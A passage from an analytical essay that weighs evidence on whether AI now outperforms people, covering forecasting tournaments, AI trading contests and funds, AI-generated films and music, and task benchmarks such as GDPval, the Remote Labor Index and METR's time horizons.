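where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Suppose the bots give an event 60% and the professionals give it 80%. The bots score −29 if it happens and +69 if it doesn't, so they can win a question with the worse forecast. If 80% was the right probability, they will average about −9 over many such questions.

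### The Metaculus Cup

An AI first won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines, on 5 September 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centers. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

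In the spring Cup, humans took the top two places and an AI from the startup Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that a season has about fifty questions and that luck plays a large part in the ranking. A narrow win on so few questions is weak evidence that the winner is the best forecaster, but AIs have now placed near the top in two consecutive seasons.

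The number of entrants also makes a high rank look more impressive than it is. A simple bot that Metaculus entered in the spring ranked 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%. But only 54 people had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and against them it still ranked 33rd, in the lower half. Points add up over the season, so a bot that answers every question will outscore most casual entrants even if its forecasts are ordinary. The September winners must have forecast much better than that, since they also beat the committed human entrants, though those people were not necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

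### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison with a team of ten Pro Forecasters, chosen for their records on the site. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 comparison, in which the Pros and the bots answered the same 99 questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it and see each other's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see what the Pros had said.

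Metaculus picked the ten best of 173 bots by their scores on other questions, so a bot could not make the team through luck on the shared questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus' own bots search the news, give the results to a language model, ask it for five forecasts and combine them. The best bots from outside developers use more elaborate versions of the same process.

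*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros won the latest round by 0.26 points per question. The table gives the bot team's score in every round so far, where 0 is a tie.

| Round | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
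| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6, calculated from the p-value |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros. If the Pros had given it 50%, the bots would have given it 41%. A score of −0.26 means the bots gave it about a quarter of one percent less, so the two teams were practically level.

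The summer result would also fit a true lead of five points for either side, so it does not establish that they are equally good. Small leads take many questions to confirm. In the spring, scores varied so much between questions that confirming a lead of 1.25 points would take about 850 questions, or more than eight such seasons, and the developers would have replaced every bot several times by then.

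The result still depends on which humans the bots are compared with. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Bots surpassed the general public much earlier. On ForecastBench, another live test, the public's median forecast fell from second place to 22nd in the year to October 2025 as language models overtook it.

Some of the humans probably used AI too. *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that Pros have access to language models, and cites an experiment with 991 people in which a GPT-4 Turbo assistant improved accuracy by 24–28%. The bots may therefore have tied with people using AI tools, which would make their result more impressive. Bots are also much cheaper and faster. A forecast from a group of top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, a startup whose bot came fifth in the September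 Cup, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models with a standard prompt would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. The best custom-built bots matched the Pros about a year before the projected date.

### ForecastBench and the market price

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half come from prediction markets and similar sites, where a price or crowd forecast already gives a probability.

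In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the startup Cassi AI, also scored better than the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, but its lead was well within the margin of error. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI victory.

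The humans in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems made theirs later, on different questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although much of their skill comes from teamwork and updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but both points are fair. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

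A second weakness is that entrants see the market price, so a system can do well by repeating it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what that would earn. On the benchmark's scale, where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50, the results for market questions in August 2026 were:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
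| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price they were shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

The baseline models did little better than a constant forecast of 50% until they were given the price, and even then their forecasts were less accurate than the price alone. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. After allowing for the number of entries, Dominus found none that clearly beat it. The superforecasters and Cassi came closest.

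Football gave a similar result. During the 2026 World Cup, researchers at Trinity College Dublin collected probabilities for each match from fans and AI systems and scored them against betting odds. The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* (2026) reports that, partway through the tournament, the AIs averaged −158 points and the human crowd −725, where 0 would match the odds. The AIs did better than the fans, but both did worse than the bookmakers. A saver choosing stocks similarly competes against prices that already combine many people's information.

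### Is there room above the best humans?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They argued that chance decides much of what happens and that skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. They contrasted this with chess, where machines have plenty of room to outperform humans because humans are slow.

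The contests have not refuted them, because they would expect a tie if machines caught up with people and then reached the same limit. The bots' progress is consistent with this, since they gained almost 19 points on the Pros between mid-2025 and spring 2026 and then only one more by summer. But a single season's change is too noisy to reveal a plateau, and bots that were about to overtake the Pros would also have had to draw level first.

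The contests also have not tested exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Metaculus' questions include gasoline prices and car deliveries as well as politics, and they resolve within months. A fair test would compare the best bots with a team of Pros using AI tools on several hundred geopolitical questions, and would define "meaningfully" in advance as a lead of a specific size.

The results rule out the view that forecasting world events needs some human judgment that language models lack. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, argued in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he had changed his mind, partly because models had begun solving important open problems in mathematics (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

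Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* uses box-office sales to argue that a better forecaster may improve only modestly on existing methods. Anyone who knows that one film is opening on three screens and another on ten thousand can already explain most of the difference in their sales. The same may be true of elections, where polls already contain much of the available information.

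### Hurricane tracks

Weather forecasting is a cleaner test than politics. Hurricane track forecasts are scored by the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's center. The human forecasters are also strong competitors, because those at the US National Hurricane Center are professionals who can see the output of many computer models.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the 2025 Atlantic season. The size of its advantage is uncertain because the season had only 13 named storms and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors.

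Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction does not cover hurricanes, but hurricane forecasting shows that experts with good tools may not have reached the limit of accuracy. The official forecasts already drew on decades of physics and some of the world's largest computers, yet they could still be improved. However, storms follow the same physics every year and leave detailed records to learn from, whereas each election has new candidates and issues.

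### Betting on the forecasts

Forecasts make money only if they are better than the market's and the forecaster bets on them sensibly. Stair AI (2026) ran a contest in which 56 AI agents bet on World Cup matches for 39 days on Polymarket, a prediction market. In 24% of bets, the agents bet against the outcome their reasoning favored. Stair AI calculated that 68% of the agents would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own probabilities. The company, which sells software for auditing agents, did not announce how many made a profit.

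The most striking gain was made by Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that he used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market. His money grew about 55,000-fold, and a gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1-in-55,000 chance of doing that. If a million people bet that aggressively, up to 18 could succeed by luck, and only they would make the news. Few people bet like that, so skill probably played a large part, though this was the result of a person using AI tools rather than of AI alone.

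FutureSearch's AI had a less dramatic result, making 6% on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio between June and September 2026. That is a respectable return, but the period is far too short to show lasting skill. Both results also come from prediction markets, which are small and attract many amateurs. Large companies' shares are probably much harder to trade profitably, because professional firms compete to act on every new piece of information.

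### The index fund as a competitor

The index fund is the simplest algorithm to have beaten professional stock pickers with real money. S&P Dow Jones Indices' SPIVA scorecards compare actively managed funds with an index after costs. In 2024, 65% of American funds that select large companies' shares earned less than the S&P 500, and about 90% did over the 15 years to the end of 2024. The scorecards include funds that closed during the period, to avoid survivorship bias. S&P earns fees from index funds, but the comparison uses public returns that anyone can check.

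The proportion of funds that trail their index rises with time because costs accumulate while luck tends to even out. If a typical fund trails its index by an average of 1 percentage point a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points, it has a 58% chance of trailing in any one year and a 78% chance of trailing over 15 years.

Whether this counts as an algorithm beating humans at stock selection depends on the task. If the task is to earn as much as possible by investing savings in American shares, a fixed rule has beaten most experts for decades. The rule is even simpler than the equal-weight formulas that beat clinical judges, since it needs no information about whether a company is good. But an index fund does not pick individual stocks, so it does not perform the task Kokotajlo asked about, which is to name the best of a thousand stocks.

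The index fund also wins without using any information that its rivals lack. It holds shares at prices that active investors have set, and Sharpe's arithmetic guarantees that it will beat the average actively managed dollar after research costs. Its success therefore mostly reflects the cost of active management and is very weak evidence of machine intelligence. People also influence the result, since a committee at S&P decides which companies join the S&P 500.

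### Language models with trading accounts

In its Alpha Arena contest in October 2025, the startup Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. The models could borrow to enlarge their bets.

| Model | Approximate return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
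| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

The six models lost 28% on average. Their results differed widely, but borrowing makes large differences easy to produce by chance. If a coin's price typically moves 2.5% a day, a trader who borrows enough to hold ten times their own money will typically gain or lose 25% of that money a day. Over 17 days, typical swings add up to about 25% × √17, or roughly 100%. Qwen's 22% gain is well within that range. The losses are better evidence of poor risk management than of poor forecasting, since the models could have bet less.

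Nof1 then ran a two-week contest in American shares. An experimental version of Grok won, although Grok 4 had lost almost half its money in the first contest. The winner may have changed because luck largely decided both contests, but the models and markets had also changed.

In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) ran a larger trial in which 21 language models managed portfolios of American shares and prediction-market contracts for 50 days, using live prices and simulated money. Models that people preferred in conversation did not reliably earn more. Fifty days is again too short to distinguish skill from luck, since even a good trader might need five years to demonstrate skill, as in the earlier example of a thousand stocks. These trials can still reveal whether a model trades recklessly.

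### Funds that run on software

Funds have longer records than contests. AIEQ, one of the best-known AI funds, is an exchange-traded fund that opened in October 2017 and used IBM's Watson system to choose American shares. By the end of 2024 it was well behind the S&P 500. One fund cannot represent all AI investing, and its technology predates modern language models, but its seven-year record is a fairer test than a seven-week contest. Across AI-driven hedge funds more widely, NBER described an early advantage that was no longer measurable after 2017.

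The strongest evidence that algorithms can beat the market comes from Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund company founded by the mathematician James Simons. In *The Man Who Solved the Market*, Gregory Zuckerman (2019) reports that the company's Medallion fund earned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018. It lost money in only one of those years. Luck is not a plausible explanation for this record, even for the best of several thousand funds.

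Medallion's programs did little better than a coin toss on any single trade. Robert Mercer, one of the company's leaders, put their success rate at 50.75%. An edge that small, like the weak signals in Gu, Kelly and Xiu's back-test, makes money only over a very large number of trades. A person could not make that many decisions, or make them consistently, so this part of the work requires a machine.

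Renaissance employed mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists to design the system. They cleaned the data, looked for patterns and replaced those that had stopped working. People could also overrule the programs, as Simons did in August 2007, when many quantitative funds suffered sudden losses and he had his staff cut Medallion's positions. The fund therefore shows that people with algorithms can greatly outperform people who pick stocks by judgment, but it does not show what the algorithms would have earned without human involvement after 1988.

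The method also works only at a limited scale. Renaissance kept Medallion to roughly $10 billion and closed it to outsiders, because larger trades would have moved prices and used up the profit. Outside investors could buy a separate Renaissance fund that held shares for longer. In 2020, when Medallion gained 76% before fees, that fund lost about a fifth of its value.

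## Films made with AI and offered to audiences

Kokotajlo's film task, taken literally, takes much longer than buying a share, which a trading program can do in an instant. A system has to make about two hours of film, get it into cinemas and sell $10 million worth of tickets before the summer ends. Software that generates video from written instructions has made the film itself far cheaper to produce since 2019. There is still no reliable report of an AI-generated film taking $10 million in cinemas, but there have been few attempts.

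### Films that never sold a ticket

Higgsfield AI, a startup that sells video-making software, produced two features in 2026. The first was *Hell Grind*, about four thieves who travel to hell. According to the entertainment site Fortress of Solitude, 15 people made the 95-minute film in 14 days for $500,000. Higgsfield presented it at an industry event in Cannes, outside the film festival's official program, and put the first 22 minutes online. Fortress of Solitude called the film "cold, lifeless, boring", but seems to have judged it mainly by the trailer.

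*The Cully Hill Boys*, a comedy about London rappers who stumble on drug money, followed in August. Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026) reports that the 110-minute film took four weeks and cost $2 million, half of it for AI computing. Semafor's reviewer liked the human screenwriter's writing best and found some of the images too polished. Higgsfield released the film free on YouTube, partly as an advertisement for its software, according to CzechCrunch's *Umělá inteligence místo filmového štábu*. Because the company chose not to charge for it, the missing box-office takings don't show whether people would have paid to see it.

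*Critterz*, an animated film about forest creatures, is intended for cinemas. Observador's *OpenAI apoia filme de animação com IA com estreia prevista para Cannes* (2025) describes a plan to make it in nine months for less than $30 million and show it at Cannes in May 2026. OpenAI supplied tools and computing power, and the Paris company Federation Studios paid for the production. Then OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, and the film missed Cannes. According to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Attempt at an AI-Generated Pixar-Style Movie Is in Shambles*, the producers were then looking for a new AI partner and hoping to release the film in early 2027. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it neither financed nor produced the film.

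### Films in cinemas

The clearest commercial test so far is *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, a 100-minute science-fiction film that the Chinese company Bona Film Group released on 23 October 2026. *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026) put its early takings at about $180,000, against a cost of $1.5 million. After three weeks the total was $270,000, according to a South China Morning Post report carried in Freedom Bunker's *China’s First Fully AI-Generated Feature Film Flops At Box Office* (2026). The same article gives a much higher cost, tens of millions of yuan. The Russian newspaper Взгляд (2026), citing the Chinese outlet Sixth Tone, later reported just under $300,000 from fewer than 70,000 viewers. At that average ticket price, the film would have needed more than 33 times as many viewers to reach $10 million.

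The first American test is *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a set of dystopian stories directed by Zack London, which opened in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026, too recently for its takings to mean much. London already has 1.6 million YouTube subscribers. TheWrap's *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* reports that his co-producer hopes to start with nearly 1,000 theaters, and the film's screening-request page lists a worldwide release date of 22 January 2027.

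London is copying the strategy of Mark Fischbach, a YouTuber who hired an independent booker to get his horror film *Iron Lung* into cinemas in January 2026. *Iron Lung* grossed 2.26 times its opening weekend in total in the United States and Canada, according to The Numbers' *Iron Lung (2026)*. If London's film has the same ratio and plays in 1,000 theaters, it needs to open at about $4,400 per theater to reach $10 million. The table compares that figure with the openings of three films made by people, using data from The Numbers and from Coyle's *A $1 million horror film and a 30-year-old franchise* (2026).

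| Film | Theaters | Opening weekend, per theater |
|---|---|---|
| *Iron Lung* | 3,015 | $6,033 |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, to reach $10 million | 1,000 (target) | About $4,400 |
| *Leviticus*, a $3.5 million horror film | 1,076 | About $2,500 |
| *The Death of Robin Hood*, starring Hugh Jackman | 1,762 | About $1,500 |

London's film would have to do much better than an ordinary small release, though not as well as Fischbach's.

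### Who did the work

No AI system made any of these films alone. The table divides the task into seven steps and shows who did each one, as far as the makers have described it.

| Step | AI's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | None described | Chose every subject |
| Script | Helped write *Sanxingdui*, by one account | Wrote *The Cully Hill Boys* and *Critterz* |
| Images and sound | Generated the images in every film, and the voices in two | Directed and selected the images; supplied the voices for *Critterz* and *Gods Don't Give Gifts* |
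| Editing | None described | Edited *Sanxingdui* |
| Rights | None described | Licensed the faces and voices in *The Cully Hill Boys*; obtained a release permit for *Sanxingdui* |
| Distribution | None described | Booked cinemas or put the film online |
| Marketing | None described | Used stars' and directors' followings, previews and trailers |

AI had its largest role in *Sanxingdui*, but accounts conflict on how the script was written. The Guardian, as relayed in Enikos' *Κίνα*, reports that Bona used its own AI tool, Bowen, for the writing. Volny's *Čína natočila první celovečerní film pomocí AI* (2026) credits people with the script. China's People's Daily criticized the producers, saying that they had assembled AI-generated sequences first and built a story around them. If so, human planning may be partly to blame for the muddled plot that many viewers complained about.

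Even the images took a lot of human labor. Chen (2026), in *China’s first fully AI-generated feature film to hit cinemas on Friday*, reports that Bona's team generated more than 1.2 million preliminary images, or about 12,000 per minute of the finished film. Reviewers checked the film frame by frame because pictures that looked fine on a phone often looked wrong on a cinema screen. The team had nearly 100 members and reworked the whole film at least five times, partly because better video models kept coming out.

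*The Cully Hill Boys* had nine directors and a staff of 28, almost half of them conventional filmmakers with no AI experience. The four stars, including the fighter Israel Adesanya, each supplied photographs and about two minutes of recorded speech, and software generated their performances. The stars first had to approve the script and their digital doubles. The software also had to be instructed not to draw modern smartphones, because the story is set in 2011.

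AI video has made it possible to produce a film within one summer, but other steps still take longer. Timothy Planagan, the screenwriter of *The Cully Hill Boys*, had worked on his script for nearly five years before Higgsfield spent four weeks filming it. London said in CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* that his team had worked 60-hour weeks for a year on *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. A film can earn money quickly once it is in cinemas. *Iron Lung* passed $10 million on its second day.

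A hit made this way would show what people can do with AI tools, as Renaissance's profits do in the stock market. The flop of *Sanxingdui* is weak evidence about what AI could do with better direction. A literal test of whether AI outperforms people at making hits would be to give a system a budget and let it make all the decisions, including whom to hire.

### Most human filmmakers fail too

Older figures give a rough estimate of the human success rate. De Vany and Walls's sample contained about 155 films a year, and slightly more than half passed the equivalent of $10 million in 2020 money. If the sample included nearly all films of that size, about 80 a year succeeded. There were roughly 700 American films and 15,000 registered scripts a year in the mid-2000s, which gives a success rate of about one film in nine and one script in 190. These rates are accurate only to an order of magnitude,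 because the figures come from different decades and a registered script is not always a serious attempt.

A cinema release doesn't guarantee success either. Koimoi's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don’t Die North America Box Office* (2026) lists ten films that the American distributor Briarcliff released in 2025. The highest-grossing took $7.2 million, and none of the others more than $1.4 million. One small distributor is not a fair sample of the industry, but these were professional films and none was a box-office success.

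A few filmmakers succeed with very little money. *Obsession*, a horror film by the 26-year-old YouTuber Curry Barker, cost less than $1 million and had taken $333.3 million worldwide by 21 June 2026, about five weeks after it opened. *Iron Lung* cost $3 million and took $51.2 million. *Backrooms*, by the 20-year-old Kane Parsons, cost $10 million and took $118 million in its first weekend. These three are famous because they succeeded, and many equally cheap films failed and were forgotten. Bahr (2026) explains in *Low-budget films from YouTubers beat ‘Star Wars’ heavyweight at the box office* that Barker and Parsons also had the backing of an experienced production company.

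The strangest comparison is *Niu Lai*, a crude Chinese animation that a mother and son spent five years making for less than 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). It grossed 64.3 million yuan (about $9.6 million), according to City News Service's *China's First Fully AI-Made Cinema Feature Draws Sparse Audiences*. It would therefore narrowly fail Kokotajlo's test, even though it was one of the year's most profitable films relative to its cost.

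AI's cost advantage is in spectacle. Bona first planned *Sanxingdui* as a live-action film, at a cost of 800–900 million yuan according to *China's first AI-made feature film seeks to offer audiences something original* (2026). By Bona's own figures, the AI version cost roughly a hundredth of that, but the cheaper spectacle did not bring in an audience. AI has not made films cheaper than the cheapest human-made ones, since the human-made *Obsession* cost less than the AI-made *The Cully Hill Boys*.

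### Why so few people bought tickets

Poor quality, dislike of AI and lack of access to cinemas could each explain low takings. For *Sanxingdui*, lack of access is the least convincing explanation. Cinemas scheduled more than 10,000 screenings for opening day, 2.8% of all screenings in China, and sold about 1.1% of the seats. That is roughly one viewer per screening, so extra screenings would mostly have been empty.

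Quality was clearly a problem. Viewers complained that characters changed appearance between shots, that lips didn't match the dialogue and that the story was hard to follow. But the film was selling badly before most of the public could see it. CNA's *China's first AI film hits cinemas but ticket sales lag* reports advance sales of only 65,000 yuan, less than $10,000, on the evening before release. People may have judged it by the trailer. Rough images alone don't seem to keep audiences away. *Niu Lai* looked much cruder, yet people went to see it, first out of curiosity and then for the story of the mother and son.

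Despite any dislike of AI, Chinese audiences watch a lot of AI-generated video when it is free. Short AI dramas on Douyin, China's version of TikTok, had more than 200 billion views in September 2026. Some people who saw the *Sanxingdui* trailer asked why they should pay for images that seemed to cost almost nothing to make. They objected to the price as much as to the technology. The film also had no stars and opened in a quiet period, during a year when Chinese ticket sales had fallen by nearly 30%.

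American filmmakers may face stronger resistance. TheWrap describes younger audiences as strongly opposed even to the idea of AI-generated films, and 86% of the audience for *Backrooms* was under 35. It may also be harder to get AI films into theaters. Cartoon Brew reports that the AMC cinema chain declined to screen *Thanksgiving Day*, an AI-made short, after it won a contest whose prize included showings before feature films. If a chain turns down AI films because it expects customers to object, audiences' dislike of AI also limits where the films can be shown.

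One flop can't show how much each cause contributed. A distributor could learn more by releasing the same film at the same price in randomly chosen cities, with posters that mention AI in only half of them. Any difference in sales would measure the effect of mentioning AI. If sales were poor in both groups despite plenty of screenings, the film or its marketing would be the more likely cause.

### A second market: music

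Songs are cheaper to make and release than films, and AI has already produced them in huge numbers as a result. The streaming service Deezer reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on its busiest days. Those tracks account for 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, which usually means that someone used software to play the tracks and collect royalties. If that rate still held, genuine listening to AI music could be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

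The gap between uploads and streams makes AI music look less popular than it might be. Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so listeners rarely come across them by accident. New tracks also compete with decades of favorites, and most new songs by people probably get few plays too. A fairer comparison would pit new AI tracks against new tracks by equally unknown human artists, with the same chance of being recommended.

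## Broad tests of professional and scientific tasks

Making films and picking shares are only two tasks, so a claim about most tasks needs broader evidence. Several groups have tested AI on hundreds of tasks from ordinary jobs, and others have given it mathematical problems that nobody had solved. Scores range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, largely because the tasks differ so much from test to test.

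### Counting tasks

There is no natural list of all tasks, and even with an agreed list, whether algorithms outperform humans overall depends on how much each task counts. For example, if a program is better than a small firm's staff at two of their four kinds of work, it could be judged better or worse overall depending on how the four are weighted.

| Task | Number per week | Total hours | Hourly wage | Who does it better |
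|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check an invoice | 900 | 50 | $20 | Program |
| Translate a letter | 80 | 40 | $30 | Program |
| Write an advertisement | 15 | 30 | $80 | People |
| Design a machine part | 5 | 30 | $100 | People |

The program is better at 98% of the individual tasks, which account for 60% of the hours but only 29% of the wages. The program and people are each better at two of the four kinds of task. If the firm listed gears, brackets and housings as separate kinds, people would be better at four of the six, although nobody's ability had changed.

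Weighting by wages can also keep a score low however many tasks programs take over, because wages respond to automation. Once a program can check invoices cheaply, firms stop paying people to do it, and the task almost disappears from total wages, as happened with arithmetic, which was once a paid occupation.

Weighting by difficulty would need a scale of difficulty. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. Going from 40% to 50% on a test may be a much bigger or smaller step than going from 80% to 90%.

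In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what people do in their jobs, and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. They found that AI has mostly improved steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. They included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so their results can't show what share of all work AI does better than people.

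### Office documents and freelance projects

OpenAI's GDPval covers 1,320 tasks from 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabeled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional, and ranks them. The work includes documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and takes a professional about seven hours on average.

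When GDPval came out in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, as Arora (2025) reports in *GDPVAL*, and a later update put the best model at roughly 74%. These figures count ties as successes, which TechRadar's description overlooks. Two equally good workers who tied on 20% of tasks would each score 60%, so parity is somewhat above 50%, and the best models have probably passed it. OpenAI has since moved on to an internal successor, GDPval v2.

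The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on whole freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, there are 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. One client wanted an existing engagement ring redrawn in 3D with a different stone. Another supplied a recorded voice-over and wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the AI succeeds if its work is at least as good.

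At the launch in October 2025, the best AI system succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or 6 of the 240. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. On 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 41.3%, or 99 projects, and the runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5, at 21.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). The best score therefore doubled about four times in a little over a year. That pace can't continue, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

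A second freelancer wouldn't score 100% on the RLI either. If two freelancers are equally good, each will sometimes do worse than the other, so parity is between 50% and 100%, depending on how often the evaluators see a tie. The best model, at 41.3%, is still below parity, but by less than the 58.7 points between its score and 100%.

GPT-5.2 took both tests. It matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of GDPval tasks and only 2.5% of RLI projects, and several things could explain the gap:

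- **Unreliable judges.** Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that GDPval's experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a sample of tasks. Ignoring ties, that is what to expect if each expert identifies the better work about 82% of the time. A model whose work was always worse would then still score 18%. Unreliable judging can therefore explain a small part of the gap, but nowhere near all of it.
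- **Length.** RLI projects took people 29 hours on average, about four times as long as GDPval tasks. But within the RLI, the July models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so length is probably not the main cause.
- **The kind of work.** Language models are at their best with text and tables. Many RLI projects need drawings, video or 3D models, which means operating professional software and checking the result by eye. GPT-5.5 once delivered a handsome picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was a crude, misshapen block.
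- **Consistency between files.** Welingelichte Kringen lists sound effects, logos, reports and data collection among the jobs AI does best. It still struggles when many files have to agree, as in a 3D model of a house that must be right from every side.

The last two explanations seem the most important. They also show how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. AI would outperform most professionals on a test of spreadsheets and reports but would fall far behind them on a test of architectural models.

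Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole occupations. This is a serious limitation for forecasting unemployment, but almost an advantage here, because the claim in question is about well-defined tasks.

### How long a task can be

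METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of a task. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on each task, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task is

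1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. METR estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023, and noted that few tasks in its collection were still too hard for the latest models. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's well-known chart might soon be obsolete.

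Marcus's main complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is that 50% is a low bar. With a horizon of 27 hours and β set to 1 for illustration, the formula implies that the model would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours, 95% of those that take 1.4 hours, and 99% of those that take 16 minutes. An employer who can easily check the work may accept 50% and rerun failed attempts, but one who can't check it may need 99%.

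A time horizon also doesn't directly compare AI with people, who fail at long tasks too. METR's November results include a more direct comparison, in which models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization tasks. Because these tasks are well defined and the models were compared with experts, this is among the best evidence for the claim, though it covers only software.

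The time-horizon results may not extend much further, because the method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The RLI results contradict that assumption for freelance work in general. The July models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that tests with mechanical scoring favor clearly defined tasks. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing much shorter horizons on the companies' own messier work.

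FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change to a software project on whether the project's maintainer would accept it, because a program can pass every automatic test and still be badly organized or hard to maintain. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A person wouldn't necessarily do better, because maintainers also reject or send back a lot of human work. A comparison would require knowing how often skilled programmers' first attempts pass the same test.

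### Mathematics

Mathematical proof is the clearest example of a well-defined task. A proof-checking program serves as McCarthy's mechanical test. Checking a proof this way requires no taste or knowledge of the market, and the result will be the same next year. The skill is in finding a proof without trying every possibility.

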